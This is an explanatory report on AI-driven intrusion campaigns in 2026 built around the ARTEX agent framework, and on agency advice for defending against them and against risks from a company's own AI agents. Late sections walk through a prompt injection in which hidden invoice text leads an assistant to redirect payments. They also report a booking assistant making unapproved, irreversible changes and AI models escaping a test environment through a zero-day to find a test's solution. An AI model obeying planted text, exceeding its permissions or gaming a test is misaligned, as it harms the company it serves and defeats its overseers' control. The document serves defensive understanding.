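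The security company CrowdStrike investigated the servers behind the campaign and published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). It judged with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Part of its evidence was that the attacker used a Chinese-developed tool, but this is weak evidence because anyone could download ARTEX. The attacker's Chinese-language prompts are better evidence. The attacker also asked Claude where people usually sell stolen Korean data, which leaves little doubt about the motive.

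CrowdStrike also suggested that the attacker was probably a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong. In one session the user had asked Claude to write a security researcher's résumé with those details. But the user may have been writing it for a friend or inventing an identity. Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, noted that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link. A man who answered a call to a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter.

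If CrowdStrike is right that one person was responsible, the case shows how automation can help a lone criminal. Claims Journal quoted Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, as saying that AI allows "one human to target many customers in a very short period of time".

### ConnectWise and its customers

Meanwhile, a spy group was using ARTEX to reach many organisations through a single supplier. The supplier, ConnectWise, sells software for managing companies' IT systems. Its Cloud Backup service copies the data that customers keep in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace, so customers give it standing permission to enter their accounts. The attackers stole the service's credentials and used them to enter customers' accounts. This is called a supply-chain compromise, and even customers with strong passwords are exposed to it.

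ConnectWise shut down several services over the weekend of 17 October, after Microsoft and other companies warned of the attack. On 21 October, in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. According to Microsoft, the group has been active since 2021 and usually breaks in to steal data. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reported that internet addresses published by ConnectWise matched those in Microsoft's own investigations. The match is good evidence that the same operators were behind both sets of attacks, but it does not show that they work for the Chinese state.

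The campaign went well beyond ConnectWise. Since September, Storm-0940 had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, including governments, arms manufacturers, banks and energy companies. Microsoft said that most of these attempts failed, but that the group gained lasting privileged access to the cloud systems of "many organizations".

The attackers made up to 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute in the ConnectWise incident, and more than 111,000 log-ons failed on 11 October alone. At that peak rate, 111,000 attempts take less than forty minutes, so the agents evidently worked in bursts. Nearly 98% of the activity ended with a locked account, so account lockout, a very old defence, stopped most of the password guessing. Lockout could not stop attackers who entered through an application the customer had already approved.

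Wiz saw similar activity at other software suppliers in October, and it overlapped with Storm-0940's. The agents studied each supplier's web applications and then tried its login and account-recovery pages. When defenders blocked an internet address, the attackers switched to another within minutes. Some sessions lasted more than a day. Most attempts failed here too, but a supplier with one weak page could have exposed all its customers.

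#### Two figures that need care

In its November notice, the FBI wrote that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, which are organisations' separate areas within a cloud service. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) instead describes attempts to sign in to that many tenants. A copy of the FBI's notice in Great Bend Post's *FBI warning* (2026), from six days after the original, also has "attempted sign-ins to", so the FBI may have corrected its text. It is safer to read the figure as attempted sign-ins than as break-ins, since Microsoft said most of the group's targeting had failed.

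The other well-known figure is that attackers got from choosing a target to privileged access in less than three hours. Microsoft, the FBI and Canada's Cyber Centre have all reported it, but it almost certainly comes from Microsoft's investigation alone, because the FBI and the Cyber Centre each cite a source for it and the Cyber Centre ties it to Storm-0940. It also applies to the fastest intrusions, since Microsoft observed it only in "multiple instances". Even so, a company could lose control of its cloud accounts within hours of its security team going home for the evening.

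### Copies, consoles and new users

The developer withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and promised not to publish any more versions. By then, according to Wiz, users had made more than 12,000 forks, copies that others can keep and change. The FBI estimated that the project received only 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, in its first ten weeks. Projects usually have more stars than forks, so either people rushed to copy the code before it disappeared or one of the figures is wrong.

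The withdrawal came too late. The 111,000 failed log-ons in the ConnectWise campaign happened three days later. Other developers keep copies online, and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO is on sale.

Researchers have tried to measure ARTEX's use by counting consoles, the web pages from which operators control it. The FBI cited more than 1,600 visible from the internet in early November. The Hacker News reported 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. The two counts are compatible because the second includes every console that appeared between June and late November, even those that had since gone offline.

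Neither count gives the number of attackers, because researchers and companies that test their own networks also run ARTEX, and one attacker may run several consoles. Careful attackers hide their consoles, which is why the FBI thought the true number of installations was probably much higher. The counts show that use grew quickly after the developer tried to stop it, though publicity about the attacks probably attracted curious researchers as well as criminals.

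States were among the new users. CrowdStrike described one campaign in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Vapor Panda, a group based in China, used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to The Hacker News, the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malware at nine.

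*What defenders need to know about ARTEX*, which Microsoft published on 25 November 2026, names six groups that had used the tool. Two of them, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, are Chinese state groups. American agencies blame Salt Typhoon for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. The other two are Storm-0940 and Storm-3358.

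Secondary reports differ on how to classify Storm-3358. In *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*, Faisal (2026) listed it among the "Chinese-nexus" groups. But when Microsoft introduced the group in *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026), it described the group as "financially motivated" and said its attacks on financial firms began in October. The name does not indicate a country either, because Microsoft uses "Storm" for any group it is still learning about. Storm-3358 may operate from China, as many criminals do, but this evidence does not show that it is a Chinese state group.

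CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as well as ARTEX. If ARTEX disappeared, its users could move to one of these rivals, much as they can already switch models.

### Do the agencies disagree?

The agencies described the same attacks quite differently. CISA wrote that AOFs change only the speed and scale of attacks, not the techniques hackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) called ARTEX a reusable framework that could support operations "on an industrial scale". It added that attacks were "not yet fully autonomous", since people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the work. In December the FBI described a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks".

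These statements are mostly compatible. A hacker can use only old techniques, leave most of the work to software and still be in charge. The agencies do not seem to see a conflict either, since the Canadian centre contributed to CISA's alert, which refers readers to the FBI's November notice.

The agencies differ more on how closely people supervise the agents. In November the FBI wrote that ARTEX needed "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting", while the Canadian centre said people oversee the operation. The FBI was describing what the software can do, while the Canadian centre was describing how hackers had used it so far. No agency has published an estimate of how often ARTEX operators step in, though Anthropic gave one for the 2025 campaign. If the Canadian centre is right, the fully automated advanced attack that the NCSC called "unlikely" in 2025 had still not happened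 by late October 2026.

CISA's claim that only speed and scale have changed is a useful corrective to talk of unstoppable AI hackers. It means a company does not need exotic new defences, and the measures in CISA's alert are familiar. Microsoft agreed that ARTEX introduces no new techniques, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*.

But the claim is slightly too strong. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reported that Amazon had described Chinese hackers using Cairn to break into several Asian universities and, allegedly, to discover a zero-day. If they did find one, at least one of the frameworks CISA named has given hackers a vulnerability they did not have before. Speed can also make a familiar technique harder to stop. A company that needs a day to approve suspending an administrator's account could stop an intruder who takes a week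 but not one who takes three hours.

The FBI's claim that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations has the least public evidence behind it. Most of the users investigators have identified are state groups with years of experience, and Microsoft wrote that they used ARTEX to speed up their existing work. The South Korean attacker might be a beginner, but the résumé, if genuine, describes a security researcher. The claim is plausible because the operator can state a goal in ordinary language, and unskilled attackers are probably harder to identify than well-known spy groups. The FBI could support its claim by describing one case in which a beginner broke into a well-defended company.

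The agencies also agree that ARTEX is noisy. Microsoft found that it does not conceal its activity by default, and the Canadian centre said that "sophisticated cyber defenders" could detect much of it. The noise does little to help a small firm without such defenders. The centre said AI-enabled attacks would "likely" become more targeted and harder to detect as the technology improves, but did not say when.

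### What the agencies have not disclosed

Public information about the results of these attacks is thin, and much of it comes from companies.

| Campaign or victims | Organisations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | Hundreds | Privileged access at "many", no number |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | Malware at nine |
| South Korean finance | Not stated | Leaks at 37 firms, not all linked to ARTEX |
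| US government and critical infrastructure | Not stated | "Numerous" incidents, no number |

Vapor Panda's campaign is the only one of these for which we have both the number of targets and the number of successes. It targeted 200 organisations and planted malware at fewer than one in twenty. That rate is low, but a person working by hand would have struggled to target that many organisations at all. Other groups may choose easier targets, so the rate may not apply to them.

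CISA did not distinguish failed attempts from break-ins when it referred to "numerous" incidents, and its spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. The FBI's December notice contains no incident count. The New York Times and NextGov reported in November that hackers had allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and ODNI, but CISA and the FBI did not name any of these agencies in the notices that followed. Several other federal departments disclosed breaches during the autumn, but outsiders cannot tell which involved an AI framework.

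Without failure rates, an agency can't tell whether a rise in attacks means a rise in victims. A thousand attempts with a 10% success rate produce 100 break-ins, and so do ten thousand attempts with a 1% success rate. An agency could therefore accurately report a tenfold increase in attempts even though the number of break-ins had not changed. Failure rates would also help companies choose their defences by showing which measures had stopped the agents.

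The agencies may have good reasons not to publish attack totals. Victims might stop reporting attacks if they feared publicity, and an attacker could compare a published total with its own list to work out how many of its break-ins nobody had noticed. But rounded totals published a few months late would carry little risk and make the warnings much easier to judge.

Some evidence suggests that the number of victims is rising. At the end of November, companies that help victims recover told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, a figure that Greig repeated. These companies profit from alarm, and publicity about ARTEX may have led more organisations to look for intruders. The companies also could not say how many of the extra breaches involved AI. Still, publicity alone is unlikely to double a company's caseload. Weeks earlier, experts had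 seen no rise in attacks corresponding to the surge in newly discovered software flaws. If AI explains much of the new increase, attackers seem to have relied mainly on weak passwords, excessive permissions and forgotten web pages.

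## What agencies tell firms to do against automated intrusions

Companies can fix weak passwords, excessive permissions and forgotten web pages themselves, and in the autumn of 2026 the agencies published advice on how to do it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security listed eight measures in its October bulletin on ARTEX. The FBI issued notices on 13 November and 5 December, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November, and CISA issued an alert on 30 November.

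The agencies agree on most of what firms should do. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None exploited a new kind of weakness, and the agency thought good standard practice could prevent nearly all of them. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) listed the usual weaknesses as credentials that programmers had left in shared code, careless settings, default or missing passwords, and poorly protected APIs, the connections through which programs request data from one another.

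The agencies differ mainly on who should act in the first minutes of an attack. The Canadian centre and CISA told companies to name in advance the people authorized to cut off an intruder. In December the FBI wanted software to cut off the intruder and people to review the decision afterwards.

### What each familiar measure interrupts

| Measure | Stage it interrupts | What can still get past it |
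|---|---|---|
| Fewer internet-facing systems | Finding targets | Attacks through a supplier or an employee |
| Patching by risk | Getting in, gaining privileges | Stolen passwords, careless settings |
| Phishing-resistant login | Getting in | Stolen machine credentials, sessions already open |
| Least privilege | Gaining privileges | Theft of whatever the account needs to read |
| Short-lived machine credentials | Getting in, moving through the network | An intruder who controls the machine that requests them |
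| Segmentation | Moving through the network | Misuse of connections the business needs |
| Protected logs | None directly, but they help defenders notice and investigate | Attacks that finish before anyone looks |
| Offline backups | Disruption at the end | Theft of data |

Taking a system off the internet stops an attack at the earliest stage, because an agent can't reach the system. The FBI wants companies to list everything they expose to the internet, including partner portals, the systems behind mobile apps and services that one department set up by itself. It also advises moving the consoles that control cloud services, network equipment and backups onto private connections. The FBI's guide for companies, *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, recommends scanning the company's addresses from outside and comparing the results with the list to find anything missing. CISA runs such scans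 free for American government agencies and infrastructure operators.

Two-step login often fails against phishing because an employee can type the one-time code into a fake website, which passes it on to the real one. A passkey or hardware key works only with the website that registered it, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse. CISA also wants companies to remove older login methods, since attackers will otherwise look for one that still accepts a password alone.

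Passkeys do little for programs, which log in without a person present. A backup program, for example, may use a years-old key that never expires. The FBI wants companies to replace such keys with tokens that expire quickly and permit only one task. An attacker who finds an expired token in a file can't use it. But an eight-hour token would outlast a three-hour intrusion, and an intruder who controls the machine that requests tokens can keep getting new ones. Limiting what each token permits therefore matters at least as much as making it expire quickly.

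Those permissions are an example of least privilege, which means giving each person, program and account only the access its task needs. If a customer portal only has to look up orders, its account should not be able to read the payroll. The Canadian centre also told companies to review the access they had granted to outside cloud applications. Attackers used this kind of access to reach ConnectWise's customers. Segmentation applies the same idea to networks, so an intruder in the portal still has to find a way into the finance system.

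Intruders may delete records of their activity, so CISA wants companies to send copies to a separate, protected system. The FBI suggests keeping login and administrative records for at least 90 days. Without these records, a supplier cannot tell its customers whether an intruder reached their data. Offline backups let a company recover from ransomware because attackers cannot reach them to encrypt them.

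Faisal reports that the NCSC also recommended limiting how many requests each account, API token and logged-in session can make. This measure is particularly suited to use against AI agents, because an agent that tries every password and page it finds would soon hit the limit. Limits on each internet address would be easier to evade, since ARTEX's users change addresses quickly.

### Which patches come first

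Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record. Companies will not be able to install every patch at once, so they need to decide which to install first. Most have used a severity score, which reflects how much damage a flaw could do in general, but not whether attackers are using it or can reach the company's copy of the software.

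On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced this approach for federal civilian agencies with Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, summarised the change as patching by real-world risk. Companies do not have to follow the directive, but CISA recommended it to them in November as a way to set priorities. It ranks each flaw by four questions:

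- Is the affected system exposed to the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have already exploited?
- Can attackers automate the exploit?
- Does the exploit give them partial or full control?

陳 (2026) explained in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* that, depending on the answers, an agency has 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade to patch a flaw. For example, the three-day limit applies if attackers are already exploiting a flaw on an exposed system and can either automate the exploit or use it to gain full control. Weekends count toward the deadline. An agency that cannot patch in time can disable the system or take it off the internet. CISA previously allowed 14 to 21 days for most flaws in its catalogue.

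Under these rules, a flaw with a middling severity score on a public login page may need a patch within days, while one with the highest score on an isolated computer can wait. This is a better use of a small team's time. But the rules give agencies 180 days, until about 7 December, to adopt the system fully, so it is too early to know whether they can meet the new patching deadlines.

Three days may also be too slow. The median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days, according to figures from the security company Checkmarx cited in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026). On 1 December the NCSC told IT teams to patch in hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A company can do this for software that updates itself, but hardly for a program it has to test first. In that case, temporarily taking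 the system offline is more realistic.

Patching every system would leave a company open to many of the recent attacks, because patches don't fix passwords left in shared code or accounts with too many permissions. AI agents chain such mistakes together, so the FBI told companies to deal first with weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems or sensitive data, even minor ones.

### What speed makes new

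The three-hour intrusions with ARTEX are one reason to respond faster, but intrusions were already fast in 2025, before ARTEX existed. The FBI cites one security firm's finding that criminals that year took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. Another firm found that data theft took 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated that year.

#### Cutting off access automatically

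Automatic containment usually means revoking a credential or isolating a computer when activity meets a condition the company has set. Isolation cuts the computer's connections to the rest of the network, ideally leaving one that the security team can use to examine it.

An intruder may stay logged in after the company disables the account, because an application typically checks a password only once per session. To revoke the intruder's access, the company also has to end open sessions, cancel tokens and look for any new credentials the intruder created. The FBI proposes an easy test in which staff log in with a practice account, disable it and see whether the open session ends. They can also ask their IT provider to demonstrate this for each application.

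None of these measures requires AI. Axios' *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (2026) described the bureau's first goal, "Defend at machine speed", as using AI to stop automated break-ins, but the FBI's guide mostly recommends fixed rules that a company chooses and tests. The NCSC's David Chismon has warned that autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Martin reported that Chismon therefore expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Futurescot described the NCSC's own long-term plan for "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches. Chismon's doubts apply to that plan much more than to a rule that disables a key after 200 requests in a minute.

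#### Deciding in advance who may disconnect what

The FBI wants each company to sort its possible responses into three groups. The first is for responses that software carries out by itself, such as limiting repeated requests to a portal. The second is for those the technician on call may carry out without asking, such as disabling an account or restricting a remote connection. The third is for anything that could interrupt an essential service, and the person responsible for that service decides whether to do it.

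The person in charge should write down beforehand what would justify taking the service offline. The FBI's examples are confirmation that an attacker controls the systems that run it, data theft in progress, and a risk to safety. The company also has to name a deputy, because the person in charge may be asleep or on a plane. A simple map of which services and suppliers depend on which systems helps the deputy judge what else a shutdown would stop.

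CISA similarly asks companies to name users who can carry out containment measures that the company has already approved and tested. The agencies therefore differ less than they first appear to, because all of them want companies to decide before an attack whether to disconnect. The FBI also wants software to carry out some of the decisions.

#### Rehearsing for hours and testing all year

The Canadian centre told companies to practise for incidents that unfold within hours. Many exercises give managers time to meet, take advice and meet again the next day. A more useful one might start on a Friday evening with the head of IT unreachable. The FBI's version succeeds only if the deputy decides without reaching the usual approver, and at least one automatic protection takes effect and notifies the right person.

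Companies also have to test their networks more often. They usually hire people to attack their networks once a year or so, but the networks change every week. If a new mistake is equally likely to appear on any day, a yearly test finds it after six months on average, and a weekly automated test finds it after three or four days. The FBI thinks automated tests can find routes to higher privileges before attackers do.

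These tools have drawbacks. They are the same kind of program as ARTEX, and a careless test can crash an old system. A list of a company's weaknesses would also be very useful to an intruder. And the tests improve security only if someone fixes the weaknesses they find.

### An invented example: a supplier on a Friday night

The following company and attack are invented. A firm with 300 employees makes parts for water companies, which order them through an online portal. An older version of the portal is still running, though nobody uses it.

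| Time | What the attackers' agents do | What would have stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | Scan the firm's addresses and find the old portal | Switching off the old portal |
| 21:30 | Find the portal's key in publicly shared code | Keeping keys out of the code |
| 21:50 | Log in with the key and send hundreds of requests a minute | A short-lived token, which would have expired |
| 22:40 | Use the key's wide permissions to read cloud settings, and find an administrator's password | Least privilege |
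| 00:00 | Log in as the administrator | A hardware key for administrators, or a private connection to the console |

At 21:50 the firm's monitoring software sends an alert to a shared mailbox. The technician on call reads it at 23:30 but is unsure whether he may disable a key that the current portal also uses. He reaches the head of operations two hours later and disables the key at 01:50, four hours after the alert.

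By then the attackers have had administrator access for an hour and fifty minutes. They have copied the customer files and created two accounts of their own, so disabling the key no longer locks the attackers out. The firm has to find the new accounts, replace every administrator's credentials and warn its customers, and it may have to close the portal for days.

Now suppose the firm has a rule that disables a machine key and ends its sessions if someone uses the key from an unfamiliar address and sends more than 200 requests a minute. The attackers lose access at 21:52, more than two hours before they would have become administrators. Customers cannot place orders until the technician issues a new key on Saturday morning. The attackers can look for another way in, but they have to start again, and the firm now knows about them.

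A technician who was on duty and authorized to act could also have stopped this attack, since 2 hours and 10 minutes passed between the alert and the administrator login. Automation helps most at night and in firms that cannot afford to have someone monitor alerts.

Patching would not have helped, because the attackers did not exploit a software flaw. Switching off the old portal was the cheapest remedy and would have cost almost nothing. But the attackers might then have tried the key on the current portal, so the firm would also have been wise to replace the key with one that had narrower permissions.

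### What automatic containment costs

Real intrusions are rare and logins are common, so even an accurate rule will mostly stop legitimate users and programs. Suppose the same supplier has 2,000 logins a day and its rule wrongly stops one in 10,000. The rule will produce about 73 false alarms a year, while the supplier may go years without a real intrusion.

The following invented figures show why the breadth of an automatic measure matters. If each false alarm stops all orders for two hours at £1,000 an hour, the rule costs £146,000 a year. If a successful intrusion would cost £2 million, the rule pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of one by more than 7 percentage points. But if each false alarm interrupts a single account for a few minutes and costs £100, the rule costs £7,300 a year, and a cut of less than half a percentage point is enough.

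The FBI recommends starting with narrow protections that staff can easily reverse, and deciding which should expire automatically and which should stay in place until someone confirms that the danger has passed. It considers a restricted mode safer than a full shutdown for some industrial and safety systems. For example, a water company might block remote access while keeping its pumps running.

Attackers can also turn automatic measures against the company. Account lockout stopped most of the password guessing in the ConnectWise campaign, but it also shuts out the account's real owner. Someone who wants to disrupt a hospital could lock out every doctor by entering wrong passwords. A company can reduce this risk by blocking the unfamiliar device first and locking the account only if there are other signs of misuse.

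Waiting for certainty gives the intruder more time to work. The FBI therefore suggests choosing in advance which signs justify acting at once, such as an employee reporting a login prompt they did not trigger. Such a report is quick to check and seldom results from a faulty detection rule.

### Old advice that many firms have not followed

Most of these measures are years old, as the agencies admit. Security specialists could reasonably object that companies that ignored the advice before will ignore it again, and that small companies cannot afford to follow it.

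The figures on patching support them. Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, as Heaton summarises it, found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue the previous year. Attackers are known to use these flaws, so organisations should have patched them first. The median time to patch had risen from 32 to 43 days, about 14 times CISA's three-day limit. Neither CISA nor the Canadian centre gave comparable figures for how many companies use phishing-resistant login or have tested their backups.

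Evidence on how much each measure helps is weaker still. Verizon found that about 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a flaw, which overtook stolen credentials for the first time as a way in. Faster patching would not have prevented all of these breaches, since some of the attackers would have found another way in. The survey also came out in May, before ARTEX. Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, described the newer attacks as logging in rather than breaking in, so a firm that spent its whole budget on patching would neglect the credentials that ARTEX's users often rely on.

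The NCSC's claim that good practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen is plausible but hard to test. After almost any break-in, investigators can point to a missing control. To find out how well the controls work, they would also need to know how often companies with those controls were attacked and how often the attackers got in. The lockouts in the ConnectWise campaign are better evidence, because Microsoft could count the failed attempts.

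Some items on the list are easier for small firms than others. Switching off an unused portal takes an afternoon, and recent phones and laptops can store passkeys. Replacing every permanent machine key is much harder, because the firm has to find the programs that use them and often rewrite part of them. Most small firms can't watch for alerts all night, so they depend on an IT provider. The FBI's guide helps by including questions to ask the provider, such as what it will contain on its own and what it will never do without approval. Asking is free, though a better service will probably cost more. A provider with access to hundreds of customers is also an attractive target.

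The guide belongs to Countershift, a 90-day campaign that the FBI began on 30 November. The Next Web's *FBI launches Countershift to help firms fight faster AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the campaign involves all 55 FBI field offices, runs until 1 March and is open to anyone from large banks to county governments. CISA and the NSA contribute expertise. Besides faster responses and better control of machine credentials, the campaign covers tampered software updates, the security of companies' own AI tools, people who pose as staff or applicants, and keeping services running during an attack. The FBI wants companies to check updates before installing them and to be able to remove a harmful one quickly. Checking updates first can conflict with the advice to patch within hours.

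According to Axios, the bureau also wants companies to know their local field office before an attack, since most make contact only afterwards. It hopes that better-prepared companies will reduce its growing caseload.

John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, doubted that the FBI's Countershift campaign would reach the organisations that most need it. He said such campaigns usually achieve little and "preach to the choir" (*Examining FBI’s New “Countershift” Cyber Resilience Initiative*, The IT Nerd, 2026). He thought the recommendations were solid and that the FBI's involvement might attract more attention. He also wanted funding for towns that cannot afford to carry them out.

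Strand is probably right about the more expensive measures, because ninety days of advice will not fund a new network or a night shift. But the FBI asks companies to start by choosing one essential service, such as a portal where customers pay bills, and testing two protections they already have. A small town could do that in a week with its existing staff and provider, and would at least learn whether anyone can disable a stolen account outside office hours.

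## The company's own AI systems as a way in

A company that follows all of this advice can still expose itself by connecting an AI assistant to its email, invoices and payment system. An attacker who can manipulate the assistant does not need to steal a password, because the assistant already has access.

The agencies worry most about agents, AI systems that use tools and take actions with little supervision. Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries, including CISA, the NSA and the NCSC, jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (1 May 2026). It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The advice is strict, given that the agencies also observed that agents are increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defence.

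### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sorted the risks into five classes and illustrated each with a hypothetical case.

| Class | What goes wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An intruder uses a procurement agent to alter contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The company sets the agent up carelessly | A support agent relies on old permissions, which lets an intruder reach billing and refunds |
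| Behaviour | The agent does something its owner did not intend | An update agent deletes firewall logs because an unauthorised user asked it to |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Agents accept one another's invented output, and one of them picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which decision caused an error | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and their records are fragmented |

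In the procurement example, the company gives the agent wide access to save time and reviews its permissions only once. An intruder then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can do everything the agent can do. In the company's records, the intruder's actions look like a trusted agent's usual work, which delays discovery. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without authority gets a trusted program to use its authority for them.

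Behaviour risks do not require an attacker, as two incidents soon after the guidance illustrated. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

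The other incident was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) explained that the models were looking for the solution to a test they were taking, and got out of the test environment partly by exploiting a zero-day in software that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. Both incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed their limits, but neither involved an outsider taking over a company's agent.

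### What the agencies recommend

Many of the recommendations apply least privilege to agents. Each agent should have its own identity, so that the company can trace actions to a particular agent and revoke that agent's access. The system should check an agent's permissions at every action, because a permission that was appropriate when the agent started may not be an hour later. Agents should also be unable to alter the logs of their own activity.

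The agencies want companies to start with small, well-defined tasks and give an agent more freedom gradually. An agent that meets an uncertain case should stop and ask a person. Before buying an agent, a company should consider simpler solutions, including dropping a task that has little value.

The agencies want a person to approve each action where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The people who design or run the system must decide which actions need approval, because if the agent decided, an attacker who had manipulated it could get around the approval.

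The agencies' advice is somewhat inconsistent. They restrict agents to low-risk tasks, but they also explain how to control high-stakes actions, recommending both human approval and agreement among several agents. Perhaps they expected companies to ignore the restriction, or low-risk tasks to grow into riskier ones.

Agreement among agents is also weaker protection than it sounds. Suppose a deceptive document fools an agent 10% of the time. Two agents that err independently would both be fooled only 1% of the time. But if they use the same model, whatever fools one will often fool the other, so both could be fooled close to 10% of the time.

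### How hidden text redirects an invoice assistant

The best-known way to manipulate an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Suppose a company has an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices:

1. The company instructs the assistant to note the amount and due date on each invoice and to keep the suppliers' records up to date.
2. An attacker emails an invoice that appears to come from a real supplier. It contains a sentence in white letters on a white background, asking for the supplier's bank details to be replaced with the attacker's.
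3. The software combines the company's instructions and the text of the invoice into a single prompt. An employee would not see the extra sentence, but the model receives it along with everything else.
4. The model treats the sentence as part of its task and asks the database to change the account number.
5. The database agrees, because the assistant has permission to edit supplier records. The company pays the supplier's next genuine invoice into the attacker's account.

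In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, NCSC technical director David C traced prompt injection to how language models work. A model does not separate instructions from data. It receives one long text and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. An attacker can use prompt injection without stealing a password or exploiting a flaw that a patch could fix.

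Older software had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a website, such as a search box, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. David C thought prompt injection might never have such a fix.

### Why filtering is unreliable

David C advised caution about filters that scan incoming documents for suspicious phrases, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions, because attackers can reword a request in endless ways. Invoices are especially hard to filter, since honest suppliers sometimes change banks and say so on the invoice, and a fraudster can use the same sentence.

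Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Other techniques make an attack harder. Developers can mark which part of a prompt is data, or train the model to give its owner's instructions priority. The May guidance also recommends filters, but as one layer among several. Monitoring can help because attackers usually need to refine their wording, and their early failures may show up as rejected requests. But David C told companies to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection entirely, and to limit what a manipulated system can do.

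### What the FBI wants people to approve

In its December 2026 alert, the FBI said attackers can hide prompts in emails, vendor invoices and customer tickets. It wants any internal company system that reads untrusted outside material to be "architecturally barred" from starting payments, modifying records or changing settings without human validation.

In practice, the company removes the assistant account's permission to change bank details, so the database rejects any such change whatever the model outputs. Telling the assistant never to make one is not enough, because that instruction is just more text in the same prompt. David C had recommended a similar rule, that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. He credited the rule to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails an invoice cannot edit the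 company's records, so an assistant reading the invoice should not be able to either.

The time employees spend on approvals depends on how the company arranges them. If it receives 400 invoices a day and an employee spends two minutes checking each one, the checks take more than 13 hours. If the employee approves payments to known accounts in one daily batch and spends ten minutes checking each of two changed bank accounts, the work might take under an hour, so the assistant would still save time.

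The person approving a change also needs information that the attacker does not control. An employee who sees only the assistant's summary may approve a false change, because the hidden text can influence the summary too. Phoning the supplier on a number already in the company's records is a much better check.

The FBI's rule does not mention data leaving the company. An assistant that cannot change records might still send a customer list to an outside address. The May guidance covers this better by requiring approval for data leaving the network.

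There is strong evidence that the weakness exists. David C wrote that people regularly report prompt injection attacks on systems that use generative AI. But the FBI did not describe a company that had lost money through a doctored invoice, so its warning does not show how common such losses are. David C feared that if developers put AI into most applications without designing for prompt injection, a wave of breaches would follow, as happened with SQL injection.

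### Staff who use unapproved AI tools

A company can't restrict an assistant it doesn't know about. Employees often use AI tools that their employer has not approved, which security specialists call shadow AI. *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on an NCSC blog post of 7 September, which cited Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved AI tools. ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know* adds that more than half did so every week.

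Microsoft found that 41% of these employees used the tools because they were accustomed to them in their private lives, and 28% because they had no approved alternative at work. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

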